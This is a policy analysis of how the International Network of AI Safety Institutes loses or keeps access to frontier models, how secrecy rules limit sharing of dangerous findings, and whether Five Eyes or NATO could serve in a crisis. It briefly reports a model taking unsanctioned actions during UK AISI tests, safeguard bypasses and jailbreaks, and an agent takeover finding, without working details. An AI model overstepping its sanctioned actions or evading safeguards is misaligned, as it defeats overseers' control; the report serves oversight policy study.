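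| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a British test | Company decision, reasons unexplained |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after a British test | Developer's permission |
| 24 September (reported) | White House asks both companies to hold new models from UK AISI | Request |
| 11 October (reported) | White House reverses its position | Request withdrawn |

### From voluntary testing to approved lists

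In May, American testing was still voluntary. CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary process" in which developers would show the government their models 30 days before broad release. The order also ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* notes.

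The Commerce Department then used a much stronger tool, export controls, which let the government keep sensitive technology from foreigners. On 12 June it barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic releases its most capable models to the public as Fable and to vetted users as Mythos, which has looser safeguards on hacking and biology. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

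The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

The order also exposed a weakness in staff loans. A British specialist on loan to CAISI would have been a foreign national inside the United States. Unless the government made an exception for visiting officials, the specialist would have lost access to both models on the same day as colleagues in London.

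Britain asked for an exemption and seems not to have got one. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office lobbied Washington for several days, but a source quoted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* saw "zero chance" of special treatment. American officials indicated they were more likely to relax the rules for all countries at once. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic had also offered the US government more early access. Only a set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

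While the order was still in force, two White House bodies, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, made a softer demand of OpenAI, asking it to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

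Constantin (2026), citing CNBC, reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the US government was also approving the lists of organisations that could use the two companies' restricted cybersecurity models. A US official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", but CNBC's sources disagreed.

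In August the administration met technology leaders to settle how it would review models before release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the process would cover only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, and that the White House might never publish the details. A foreign institute therefore couldn't know how long an American review would take or what would end it.

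### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to American organisations only. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the company had not submitted the model to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute before a release. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested beforehand even though OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as "critical". Whatever the American government's intentions, it had not stopped all British testing of powerful new models.

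Anthropic did not explain the omission. Its launch announcement said only that it was working with the US government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad. Politico took the omission as a sign that Anthropic had agreed to the White House's request. If so, the request was at least three weeks old when the press revealed it.

Anthropic may instead have applied the launch's American-only terms to everyone. But Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI still got to test Mythos 5, which had similar terms.

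The incident in UK AISI's own tests in July could also have contributed. Mythos 5 had taken most of the unsanctioned actions, and Anthropic afterwards paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company never linked its decision to those findings.

UK AISI still had some access to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, and Fable 5.1 went on general release. A British tester could have attacked Fable's safeguards like any other customer, but would have needed Mythos to measure what the model could do without them.

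The larger loss was access before release. In earlier work, Anthropic had given government testers models at several stages of development, along with unpublished configurations and data from its safeguards. When testers find a weakness before release, the developer can fix it before anyone exploits it, but after release others may find it first.

On 24 September Politico reported the White House's request to both companies and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official gave two reasons for the request. The United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

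The security reason has some merit when a model is very good at finding software flaws, because whoever has it first can repair their own systems before others learn where the holes are. UK AISI works with Britain's security agencies, so an American official might worry about how Britain would use the model as well as about leaks. But this justifies a head start of only days or weeks, and the case weakens once the model is public. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, as Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Keeping those models from British testers after that date would have protected very little.

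The official also told Politico that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier model". This is hard to check. UK AISI had received the original Mythos in April and Astra in September, but American agencies might have seen both first. If so, the order of testing had not changed, but Britain's turn no longer came before the release.

A rule giving American agencies first access could shorten or eliminate Britain's early access without any ban. The June executive order envisaged 30 days of government access before a broad release. If American agencies used the first ten days, UK AISI would have 20. If they used all 30, it would get access on the same day as the public.

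In public, the Cabinet Office told ITPro that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested Astra, and that no country could tackle these risks alone (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that officials privately worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

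The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October. According to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account in The Straits Times, American developers could again give Britain early access without upsetting the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The hold itself may have lasted longer, about 40 days if it began with Mythos 5.1.

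### Why a request was enough

The White House didn't need a law to stop developers from showing new models to UK AISI, because no law required them to show it anything. A developer that withdraws voluntary access can expect some awkwardness with the institute but no legal penalty, so the choice is fairly easy when a more powerful government asks it to stop.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had strong reasons to keep the administration happy. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's two newest models offline worldwide, and Anthropic had spent weeks negotiating their return. Both companies needed the government's cooperation to offer restricted models to more customers. The September request had no published penalty for refusal, but executives could easily imagine one. OpenAI executives had said in June that the promised voluntary framework did not exist yet.

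British law could only partly reduce American control over access. Parliament could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain. Companies would then have a good reason to turn down an informal American request to withhold a model, because complying would risk losing British customers. But a company facing a binding American export order would have to break either American or British law, or keep the model out of Britain. The American government also has far more influence than the British government over companies whose headquarters, staff and computers are mostly in the United States.

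A written agreement with a developer might help more than goodwill alone. Google DeepMind promised UK AISI priority access in a memorandum with the British government. The press named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the September request, so it is unclear whether Google received a similar one. Nobody has publicly tested whether its memorandum would hold up under American pressure.

The request also came from people with a growing role in CAISI, UK AISI's closest partner. Lutnick reportedly invited Sean Cairncross, who heads the Office of the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, to manage CAISI together. If they accepted, a British request for help in an emergency could go to the same people who decide whether Britain may see the model.

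### What access the other members had

The other members had little early access to lose. UK AISI received the original Mythos in April, but the EU's AI Office and the institutes in Japan, Canada, Australia and Singapore did not. Their governments were still worried about the model. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said it deserved the attention of all finance ministers, but Canada's institute could not test it.

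According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company extended the partner programme for that first model to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A bank or software company that used the model to find its own weaknesses could have told its government what it saw. Such a report would be much less useful than a test by the national institute, because a partner looks for flaws in its own systems and does not measure how dangerous the model is.

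Even that route was closed at first for Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use. There is no sign that any other member of the Network tested it before release. Japan's and South Korea's agreements with OpenAI would not have covered an Anthropic model. Australia's memorandums with developers gave it no right to test on demand. Canada and Singapore do not appear to have published any agreement that would have guaranteed them access.

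The EU's power to request access under the AI Act put it in a stronger legal position than the others, but there is no public evidence that it got access to Mythos 5.1 this way. The Commission could have addressed a request to the Irish company through which Anthropic supplies its models in Europe. But the Act applies to models on the European market, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to Americans. The Commission could have argued that Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, was on sale in Europe. It does not seem to have tried this in September, and a dispute could easily have outlasted the hold.

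European rules indirectly helped bring about independent testing. Anthropic hires outside evaluators under a compliance framework that covers both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law. The Fable 5.1 system card names three private testers that attacked the model's cyber safeguards: Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan. Trajectory Labs alone spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. But Anthropic chose the testers and published the results. In an emergency, the AI Office could read the system card but would have no test logs of its own.

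In April, the Network's members outside the United States could get an independent view of Mythos only from UK AISI. When Britain loses access to a model, the smaller institutes also lose their most likely source of information about it. Sharing test software or lending staff would not fix this. Open-weight models don't pose the same problem, because any institute can download them.

### What the reversal shows

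The episode may show that even America's closest ally can lose access when it matters most. The June order is stronger evidence of this than the September request. It took effect within a day, over a security concern, and Britain's appeal to the top of the American government seems to have failed. It lasted 18 days, which is far too long to wait in an AI crisis. If an emergency involving Mythos 5 had begun on 13 June, UK AISI would have had to respond without working access to the model.

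September is weaker evidence for this reading because there was no crisis at the time. A White House that wants to go first in routine testing might still call London within the hour if an attack were under way in both countries. CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, only weeks after the export block, so they could clearly still work together. But Kimi K3 was a Chinese model, so the American government had no head start of its own to protect.

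The other reading is that Washington values the partnership and corrected a mistake quickly. UK AISI's access to Mythos 5 in July supports this reading, since other users outside the United States apparently still had to wait. The September hold also ended without a new British law or any public concession from London. Britain was instead preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). This was unlikely to please Trump, who had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

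Nobody has publicly explained the reversal. The White House may have yielded to Britain, or it may have finished reviewing the models, in which case the hold ended as planned and is little evidence about the partnership. Reuters saw a softer American stance on international AI safety and noted that, two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents. If the stance did soften, Britain may have benefited from a general policy change that could later be undone.

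Internal messages about why the hold ended would help decide between the two readings, but they may stay secret for years. The dates on which CAISI and UK AISI received each new model would be almost as useful. If Britain regularly got models a few days after CAISI and well before release, the partnership would look solid. If it got them early only when they were no more dangerous than their predecessors, the first reading would be closer to the truth. The partnership would be tested hardest if a new model alarmed the US government as much as Mythos 5 did in June and the American review was still unfinished.

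Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to "vetted organizations" and no longer describes them as American, which suggests that the access rules have loosened. The product page has no information on whether UK AISI tested the model before release.

No written arrangement on access appears to have followed the reversal. The non-binding US-UK agreement of September 2025 was already in place during both interruptions. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that UK AISI could no longer take its access for granted. That seems the right assumption for emergency planning. The US government may well value British testing, but Britain has no published promise of access, or even of a warning before access ends.

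## Dangerous findings that cannot be freely shared

An institute that keeps its access to a model may still not be free to tell its partners what it found. If the finding concerns biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, several rules can keep it secret, each controlled by different people.

### Why a finding about a public model can be secret

Someone who gets past a public chatbot's safeguards and asks how to make a dangerous pathogen will receive plausible answers, some right and some wrong. An amateur can't tell which are right, but experts in a government laboratory can. Once they have marked an answer as correct, their verdict may be more useful to an attacker than the answer itself.

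The verdict can also reveal what a government knows. To judge whether a model's attack code is unusually good, experts might compare it with hacking tools that their intelligence service has collected from a foreign state. If they published the comparison, that state would learn which of its tools the service had seen.

The United States includes experts of this kind in its testing. CAISI chairs a taskforce called TRAINS, whose first members included the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers often gave it models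 with their safeguards reduced or removed. Its agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments.

Such environments can protect the testers' own secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and developers both need to keep some information private, and that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly. Secret questions that an agency sends through an ordinary account may end up in the developer's logs. Running the model inside a government facility can prevent this, but then only people with clearance may be able to read the results.

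President Trump's June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing also called for a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Under the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can decline to hand over their models, but they can't opt out of the assessment and may never learn the result. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

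The order allows officials to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention allied governments. It also doesn't name CAISI, UK AISI's usual partner in Washington, among the bodies the NSA director must consult. CAISI could therefore know about a dangerous result without the authority to pass it on.

CAISI has also published less. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. In November, ABC News still said the centre had stopped publishing its research. The joint assessment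 of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July was an exception. The pause is a loss for the smaller institutes, which could read CAISI's public reports without needing permission.

### Who can lift each barrier

The times below are estimates, except for the two documented cases.

| Barrier | Who can lift it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The official who classified the finding, or a superior | Hours if a senior official insists; otherwise no deadline |
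| Originator control | The agency or ally that supplied the secret | As fast as the slowest supplier replies |
| US law on nuclear weapons information | The Department of Energy and other authorised officials, within special agreements with allies | Days under an existing agreement; months or years without one |
| US export controls | The Commerce or State Department | Often weeks for a licence; 18 days for the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models |
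| The developer's confidentiality terms | The developer | Hours if it is willing |
| Danger that the finding instructs an attacker | Whoever can repair the fault | One business day for the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent; perhaps never for a model that people have already downloaded |

American classification rules apply to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A student who discovers a jailbreak and posts it online has not leaked classified information, but an official may be able to classify the same jailbreak if CAISI discovers it. However, a 2009 presidential order lets the head of an agency disclose classified information to people who wouldn't normally qualify to receive it, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. An agency could use this exception to share a finding with a foreign institute during an AI crisis, but only if someone at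 the agency thinks to do so in time.

Originator control means that whoever supplied secret information decides who else may receive it. If a CAISI report contains a paragraph from the NSA that relies on a tip from a third country's intelligence service, CAISI can't send that paragraph to Canada until the NSA agrees, and the NSA has to ask the third country first. The rule is useful because intelligence services would share much less if recipients could pass everything on. But a taskforce of more than ten agencies has many potential suppliers whose permission may be needed, so the quickest solution is often to cut the restricted paragraph and send the rest.

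Nuclear weapons information has its own US law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials as secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". How far this applies to private work is unsettled, but in principle a chatbot that worked out a real design detail might create secret information on its developer's servers. The United States can give such information to a foreign government only under a special agreement. Britain has had one since 1958, and no other member of the Network has one as broad.

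Export controls can apply even to information that isn't classified. Just Security notes that today's models can probably generate technical information covered by American arms-export rules, and gives the example of a foreign user seeking code for a missile guidance system. CAISI might need a licence to send a log of such an answer to Seoul, although a tester there might get a similar answer from the public model.

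The June order on Anthropic's models may also have made companies more cautious about foreign partners. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports a disputed claim that Anthropic prompted the order by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. Companies that believe this will probably ask Washington before letting an institute send findings abroad.

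Developers' terms protect trade secrets and the details of their safeguards. A thorough report on a jailbreak could easily reveal how those safeguards work, because testers such as those at UK AISI have seen their internal details. The June executive order likewise provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements when developers give the US government access.

Other governments can't read the full American framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A partner institute therefore can't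 tell in advance whether a developer's consent would be enough.

How dangerous a finding is depends mostly on whether someone can repair the fault. When CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent's computer, it told OpenAI privately. OpenAI's public account, published about two months after the work, gives the success rate and the general type of attack but leaves out the steps. For the British findings, it gives the number of vulnerability reports and describes the repairs but includes no working jailbreak. UK AISI also restricts who sees much of its own research. Even after a repair, the details may stay dangerous if the same trick works on a rival's model.

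### One finding and ten members

Suppose the model in the earlier example is American, and CAISI finds the phrasing that makes it give out attack code. The code exploits a flaw in software that runs power stations, and the software's maker has no patch yet. The NSA adds a paragraph on a foreign state that already uses the flaw.

The full evidence would consist of the phrasing, the code, the test logs, the NSA's paragraph and some details of the developer's safeguards. A summary would identify the model and the type of software at risk and estimate how skilled an attacker would need to be. A bare warning might only tell power companies to disconnect certain systems from the internet until further notice.

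No government appears to have published a list of which findings it would share with whom. The following estimate for the first two days of a crisis is based on each member's security ties with the United States, its institute's place in government and its likely use for the information.

| Member | Most likely to receive | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Full evidence | CAISI made the finding, though it may not see everything the NSA knows |
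| United Kingdom | Full evidence, perhaps without the NSA's paragraph | Close intelligence ties and a team that can repeat the test |
| Canada | Summary for the institute; more for the intelligence agencies | Close intelligence ties, but the institute is part of the innovation department |
| Australia | Summary for the institute; more for the intelligence agencies | Close intelligence ties, but the institute is new |
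| France | Summary | INESIA comes partly under the defence and security secretariat, so it can probably handle secrets |
| European Union | Summary, once the developer agrees | The AI Office regulates the developer |
| Japan | Summary | An ally that could test the repair in Japanese |
| South Korea | Summary | An ally that could test the repair in Korean |
| Singapore | Bare warning, then a summary | Strong testers, but the institute is based at a university |
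| Kenya | Bare warning, or nothing before publication | No known agreement with the United States on AI testing |

Several of these governments have general agreements with the United States on protecting classified information, including Japan and the EU, which both signed in 2007. These agreements govern how the recipient stores and handles the information, but they don't require anyone to share it.

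The order of the table has little to do with need. A power station in Kenya may run the same software as one in Texas, and to protect it, its operators need to know which systems to disconnect, but they don't need the attack code. A warning without the code can therefore be enough if it includes an instruction. A vague warning causes delays, as Services Australia found with OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

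Software flaws can also be patched, which avoids most of these barriers. The Federal Register text sets up a clearinghouse in which US agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators find flaws and coordinate patches. It mentions no foreign partners, but when a software maker releases a patch, customers abroad can usually install it as soon as US customers can. They don't need to know that an AI model was involved. There is no equivalent for a pathogen, so if the finding concerned biology, the other members would depend on the developer to repair its safeguards and on someone to tell them if the repair failed.

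If UK AISI had found the phrasing without using American secrets, the developer's terms would still apply, but British officials could decide on the classification themselves and would not need the NSA's consent to tell Canada or Kenya. This independence is a good reason for more than one institute to be able to test dangerous abilities, even if the tests overlap.

### What wider sharing might cost

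If institutes shared more of their results, they would avoid some duplicate work, and those without access to a model would still learn about its risks. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) lists both benefits but warns that AI companies might be less willing to allow voluntary testing if they knew the results would be shared more widely.

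Companies could reasonably worry about institutes sharing findings across the Network. A company that shows an unreleased model to UK AISI has to trust one institute, and sharing with the whole Network would mean trusting nine more, one of which is a regulator. A worried company can usually stop cooperating, but none appears to have publicly withdrawn access for this reason. The argument is also weaker in a crisis over a public model, because the company will usually want help checking its repair and may have little hope of keeping the fault quiet.

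One approach is to share different amounts of detail with different recipients. The Canadian institute's 2026 advice favours openness by default but distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. The developer may need every detail of a vulnerability, while the public should get nothing that would help an attacker. The advice names members of the Network as possible recipients of jailbreak methods, provided the transfer is secure. It would limit sharing of datasets on weapons or cyberattacks to vetted recipients with a legitimate need.

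Adan and colleagues suggest that methods for testing national security risks may be best kept to institutes whose countries already share intelligence and have suitable security. Kenya could receive a jailbreak under the Canadian approach, but probably not under this more restrictive one.

For emergencies the narrower circle is more realistic, because officials will be reluctant to trust a new recipient in the middle of a crisis. But an institute that only ever receives warnings, without the evidence behind them, has less reason to lend its translators to the others. Sorting the information as well as the recipients would help. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, does this for the British and American institutes and recommends monitoring the factors that affect such decisions, since they change.

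The institutes could also prepare for writing unclassified summaries by agreeing in advance on a one-page form, with blanks for the model version, the type of harm, the skill an attacker needs, the testers' confidence and the recommended action. A classification official could approve the form beforehand and later check only what the testers had filled in. According to ISED, CAISI already has a template for evaluation reports, which could be a starting point.

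Summaries are hard to check because they leave out the evidence readers need to judge the work. Some useful details carry little risk, though. In one of the Canadian institute's examples, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Publishing that range reveals nothing about the questions, and it would keep a minister from overinterpreting a rival model's score of 87%.

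Institutes could also share the test method without the result. CAISI could send its partners the test program, the settings and a description of how it wrote the questions, with a few harmless examples in place of the real ones. Each partner would then write its own questions and test the public model. The partner would own the result, so American originator control would not normally apply to it.

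This would be slow, because writing good questions about pathogens or power stations takes specialists whom many institutes lack. Parts of the method can be sensitive too. Adan and colleagues consider evaluation software safe to share, but they expect some institutes to hold back techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. If CAISI suddenly asked its partners to test a particular model's ability to attack power stations, the partners could guess what CAISI had found, so the official who classified the result might forbid the request. Institutes can avoid this problem by exchanging their methods before a crisis, when there is no result to protect.

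## Five Eyes and NATO as alternative channels

Governments that need to exchange secret findings in a crisis could bypass the institutes and use alliances that already handle secrets. Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. NATO is a military alliance of 32 European and North American countries. Both have cleared staff, secure networks and officials on duty at night, which the Network lacks. But each includes only four of the Network's ten members.

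### How Five Eyes pools its work

Five Eyes grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War. A 1943 agreement set rules for exchanging staff and handling secret material. The two countries signed a peacetime agreement in March 1946, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. The governments kept the agreement's existence secret until 2005, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022). The agreement originally covered intercepted communications, but the partnership now covers all kinds of intelligence.

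*International Partnerships* (2023), by the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, is the best public description of how the partners work together. It relies on evidence from British agencies, which had good reason to praise their allies, and the published version has many redactions. Still, it describes habits that the institutes would need in a crisis.

Five Eyes partners share intelligence by default and need a reason to withhold it, while members of the AI safety institute network only "may" share results where appropriate. The Five Eyes partners also sometimes divide up subjects, usually by geography and existing expertise, and rely on each other's analysis. Britain's Chief of Defence Intelligence told the committee that he needed to be able to phone his opposite number and get an answer the next day.

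The partners also pass urgent work around the world, a practice they call "follow the sun". Imagery analysts at RAF Wyton, a British base, hand a task to colleagues in the United States and Canada. They pass it on to analysts in Australia and New Zealand, who return it to Britain. The facility at Wyton was also built for staff from all five countries to work side by side.

In the earlier example of a model that gives out attack code, a British team could try to break the developer's fix until evening, then send its logs and untried ideas to Washington. An Australian team could take over a few hours later. The institutes already share a log format, Inspect's, but they would also need the same version of the model in each country and people who had practised the handover.

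Five Eyes doesn't require its members to reach a joint conclusion. Analysts in different countries sometimes interpret the same material differently, and the Chief of Defence Intelligence valued this as a guard against groupthink. In an AI crisis, such disagreement could leave governments acting on conflicting findings, as could also happen in the Network.

### Joint work on AI

In 2025 and 2026, the partners' public work on AI consisted mostly of advice.

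| Date | Joint work | Countries taking part |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI | US, UK, Australia, New Zealand |
| December 2025 | Guidance on AI in industrial control systems | All five, with Germany and the Netherlands |
| 1 May 2026 | Guidance on adopting AI agents | All five |
| 22 June 2026 | Statement on frontier AI and cyber risk | All five |
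| 25–26 August 2026 | Meeting of home affairs and security ministers | All five |

Six agencies published the guidance on agents: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of Britain and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). Senior leaders of the same six agencies signed the June statement.

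That statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, warned that frontier models would transform hacking and cyber defence within months. The signatories advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, deal with unsupported software, limit access and rehearse for incidents. The advice is sensible, but the signatories acknowledged that none of it was new. They published no test results for any model. The American order on Anthropic's newest models, then ten days old, also applied to citizens of the other four countries.

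In August, the ministers dealt with subjects closer to the institutes' work. According to the Five Country Ministerial (2026) communiqué, they discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny and shared lessons from tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency. Each country had held its own exercise, and the ministers did not announce a joint one.

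The ministers also committed to working with industry on "timely access to frontier models". The commitment evidently did little to protect Britain, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 within a week without a British test.

The five countries do not appear to have made any joint public response to an AI incident. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published its own notice on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement. The notice summarised the incident, recommended precautions for using agents and referred readers to the guidance from May. Nothing in it suggested that the agency had evidence beyond what OpenAI had disclosed. In September, the NSA (2026) joined two other US agencies, but no foreign partners, in warning that Chinese companies were using American models' outputs to train their own.

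The agencies may have shared more in private, since intelligence services seldom announce such exchanges. UK AISI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its own incident in July. The centre is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which works with the Australian Signals Directorate every day. A confidential British warning could therefore have reached Canberra within hours, although someone there would still have had to call Australia's AI Safety Institute. In the Medicare case, the Directorate heard about the break-in four days before the institute did.

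Britain and Canada have already adopted this route on paper, in their renewed AI partnership of October 2026.

The five defence ministries are also building Project Arcadia, a shared platform for AI and command data. The Department of War's *FORGING THE DIGITAL BATTLESPACE* (2026) describes the platform's aim as giving allied forces a common picture of events. Civilian institutes probably won't have access to it, and nothing in the description suggests it could test a model.

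### What NATO could offer

NATO's most useful procedure for a crisis is political consultation under Article 4 of its founding treaty, which any member can request if it considers its security threatened. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a representative, met the same day. Estonia requested consultations later that month over Russian aircraft, and the Council met four days after the request. A member government could also use Article 4 to get its allies' attention quickly in an AI emergency, but the meeting could not establish whether a developer's repair worked.

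NATO also has a small standing arrangement to lend specialists, which the Network lacks. Its cyber rapid reaction teams are on call around the clock to assist members that request help. In 2023 the allies added a virtual support scheme through which members can offer each other help after a serious cyberattack.

Individual allies still do much of the practical work. In July 2022, Iranian hackers disrupted Albanian government services. The North Atlantic Council condemned the attack and promised support in September, while the United States sent a Cyber Command team to search Albanian networks. A similar team could help remove a misbehaving AI agent from a government's computers, but finding out why the agent misbehaved would take different specialists.

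NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, mainly concerns the allies' own use of AI in defence. Its six principles include reliability and traceability. The 2024 revision calls for testing across the alliance, partly through test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's programme for defence start-ups. These centres could check whether a military system works as intended. NATO does not appear to have published an evaluation of a frontier model or announced an agreement with a developer to test one before release.

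NATO would be most useful if a hostile state used AI to attack a member. Companies and an institute caused the incidents of 2026 by accident, so there was no hostile state to deter.

### Who would be left out

| Network member | Five Eyes | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | Partner |
| France | No | Yes |
| European Union | No | No, though 23 of its 27 states are members |
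| Japan | No | Partner |
| South Korea | No | Partner |
| Singapore | No | No |
| Kenya | No | No |

The United States, Britain and Canada belong to both alliances and would lose least if AI cooperation moved to them. Australia would keep its closest partners through Five Eyes. France belongs to NATO but not to Five Eyes, whose members share more with each other. NATO's partner countries attend some meetings but have no right to call for consultations under Article 4.

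Using Five Eyes and NATO channels would benefit some countries outside the Network. Germany and Italy, which signed the Seoul Statement but did not join the Network, are in NATO. New Zealand is in Five Eyes, and its National Cyber Security Centre was already using frontier models in June, according to the centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026). The centre did not name the models, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline at the time.

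The members outside both alliances have abilities that the others would lack, including Singapore's experience with multilingual testing, the Japanese and Korean institutes' language skills, and the AI Office's legal powers. A Five Eyes team could examine a dangerous finding in private and still not notice that the developer's fix didn't work in Korean.

Excluded countries could get some information through other relationships. The Australian Signals Directorate works with signals agencies outside Five Eyes, and Cyber Daily reports that Australian and Singaporean ministers have discussed cooperation on AI and cybersecurity. Sharing is more difficult between the EU and NATO because a long dispute between Turkey and Cyprus has limited the classified information the two organisations can exchange. In each case, the excluded country would probably receive less information and receive it later.

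### Speed and secrecy against expertise and trust

The best argument for using Five Eyes is that the NSA already belongs to it. CAISI might have no authority to pass on the NSA's classified assessment of a model, but the NSA could send it to GCHQ over an existing secure channel, and GCHQ could brief cleared staff at UK AISI. GCHQ would still need the NSA's permission for that briefing under originator control, but the officials handling the request would be used to the process.

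The recipients might not be able to do much with the finding. Signals agencies employ excellent hackers, but they probably have few biologists or people who have spent months attacking a chatbot's safeguards. Suppose GCHQ tells the Australian Signals Directorate which phrasing makes the model give out attack code. The Directorate could confirm that the code works. It would want the Australian institute to find out how often the phrasing succeeds and whether rival models have the same fault, but the institute's testers might lack the clearance to see the phrasing. This is less of a problem in Britain and the United States because their institutes already work with intelligence agencies.

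Findings that pass through intelligence channels may also be harder to publish. If UK AISI had included an ally's secret material in its April results on Mythos, it would have had to remove that material before publishing the results. Secret organisations can publish together, as the cyber agencies have done, but so far those agencies have published general advice on AI rather than results for particular models.

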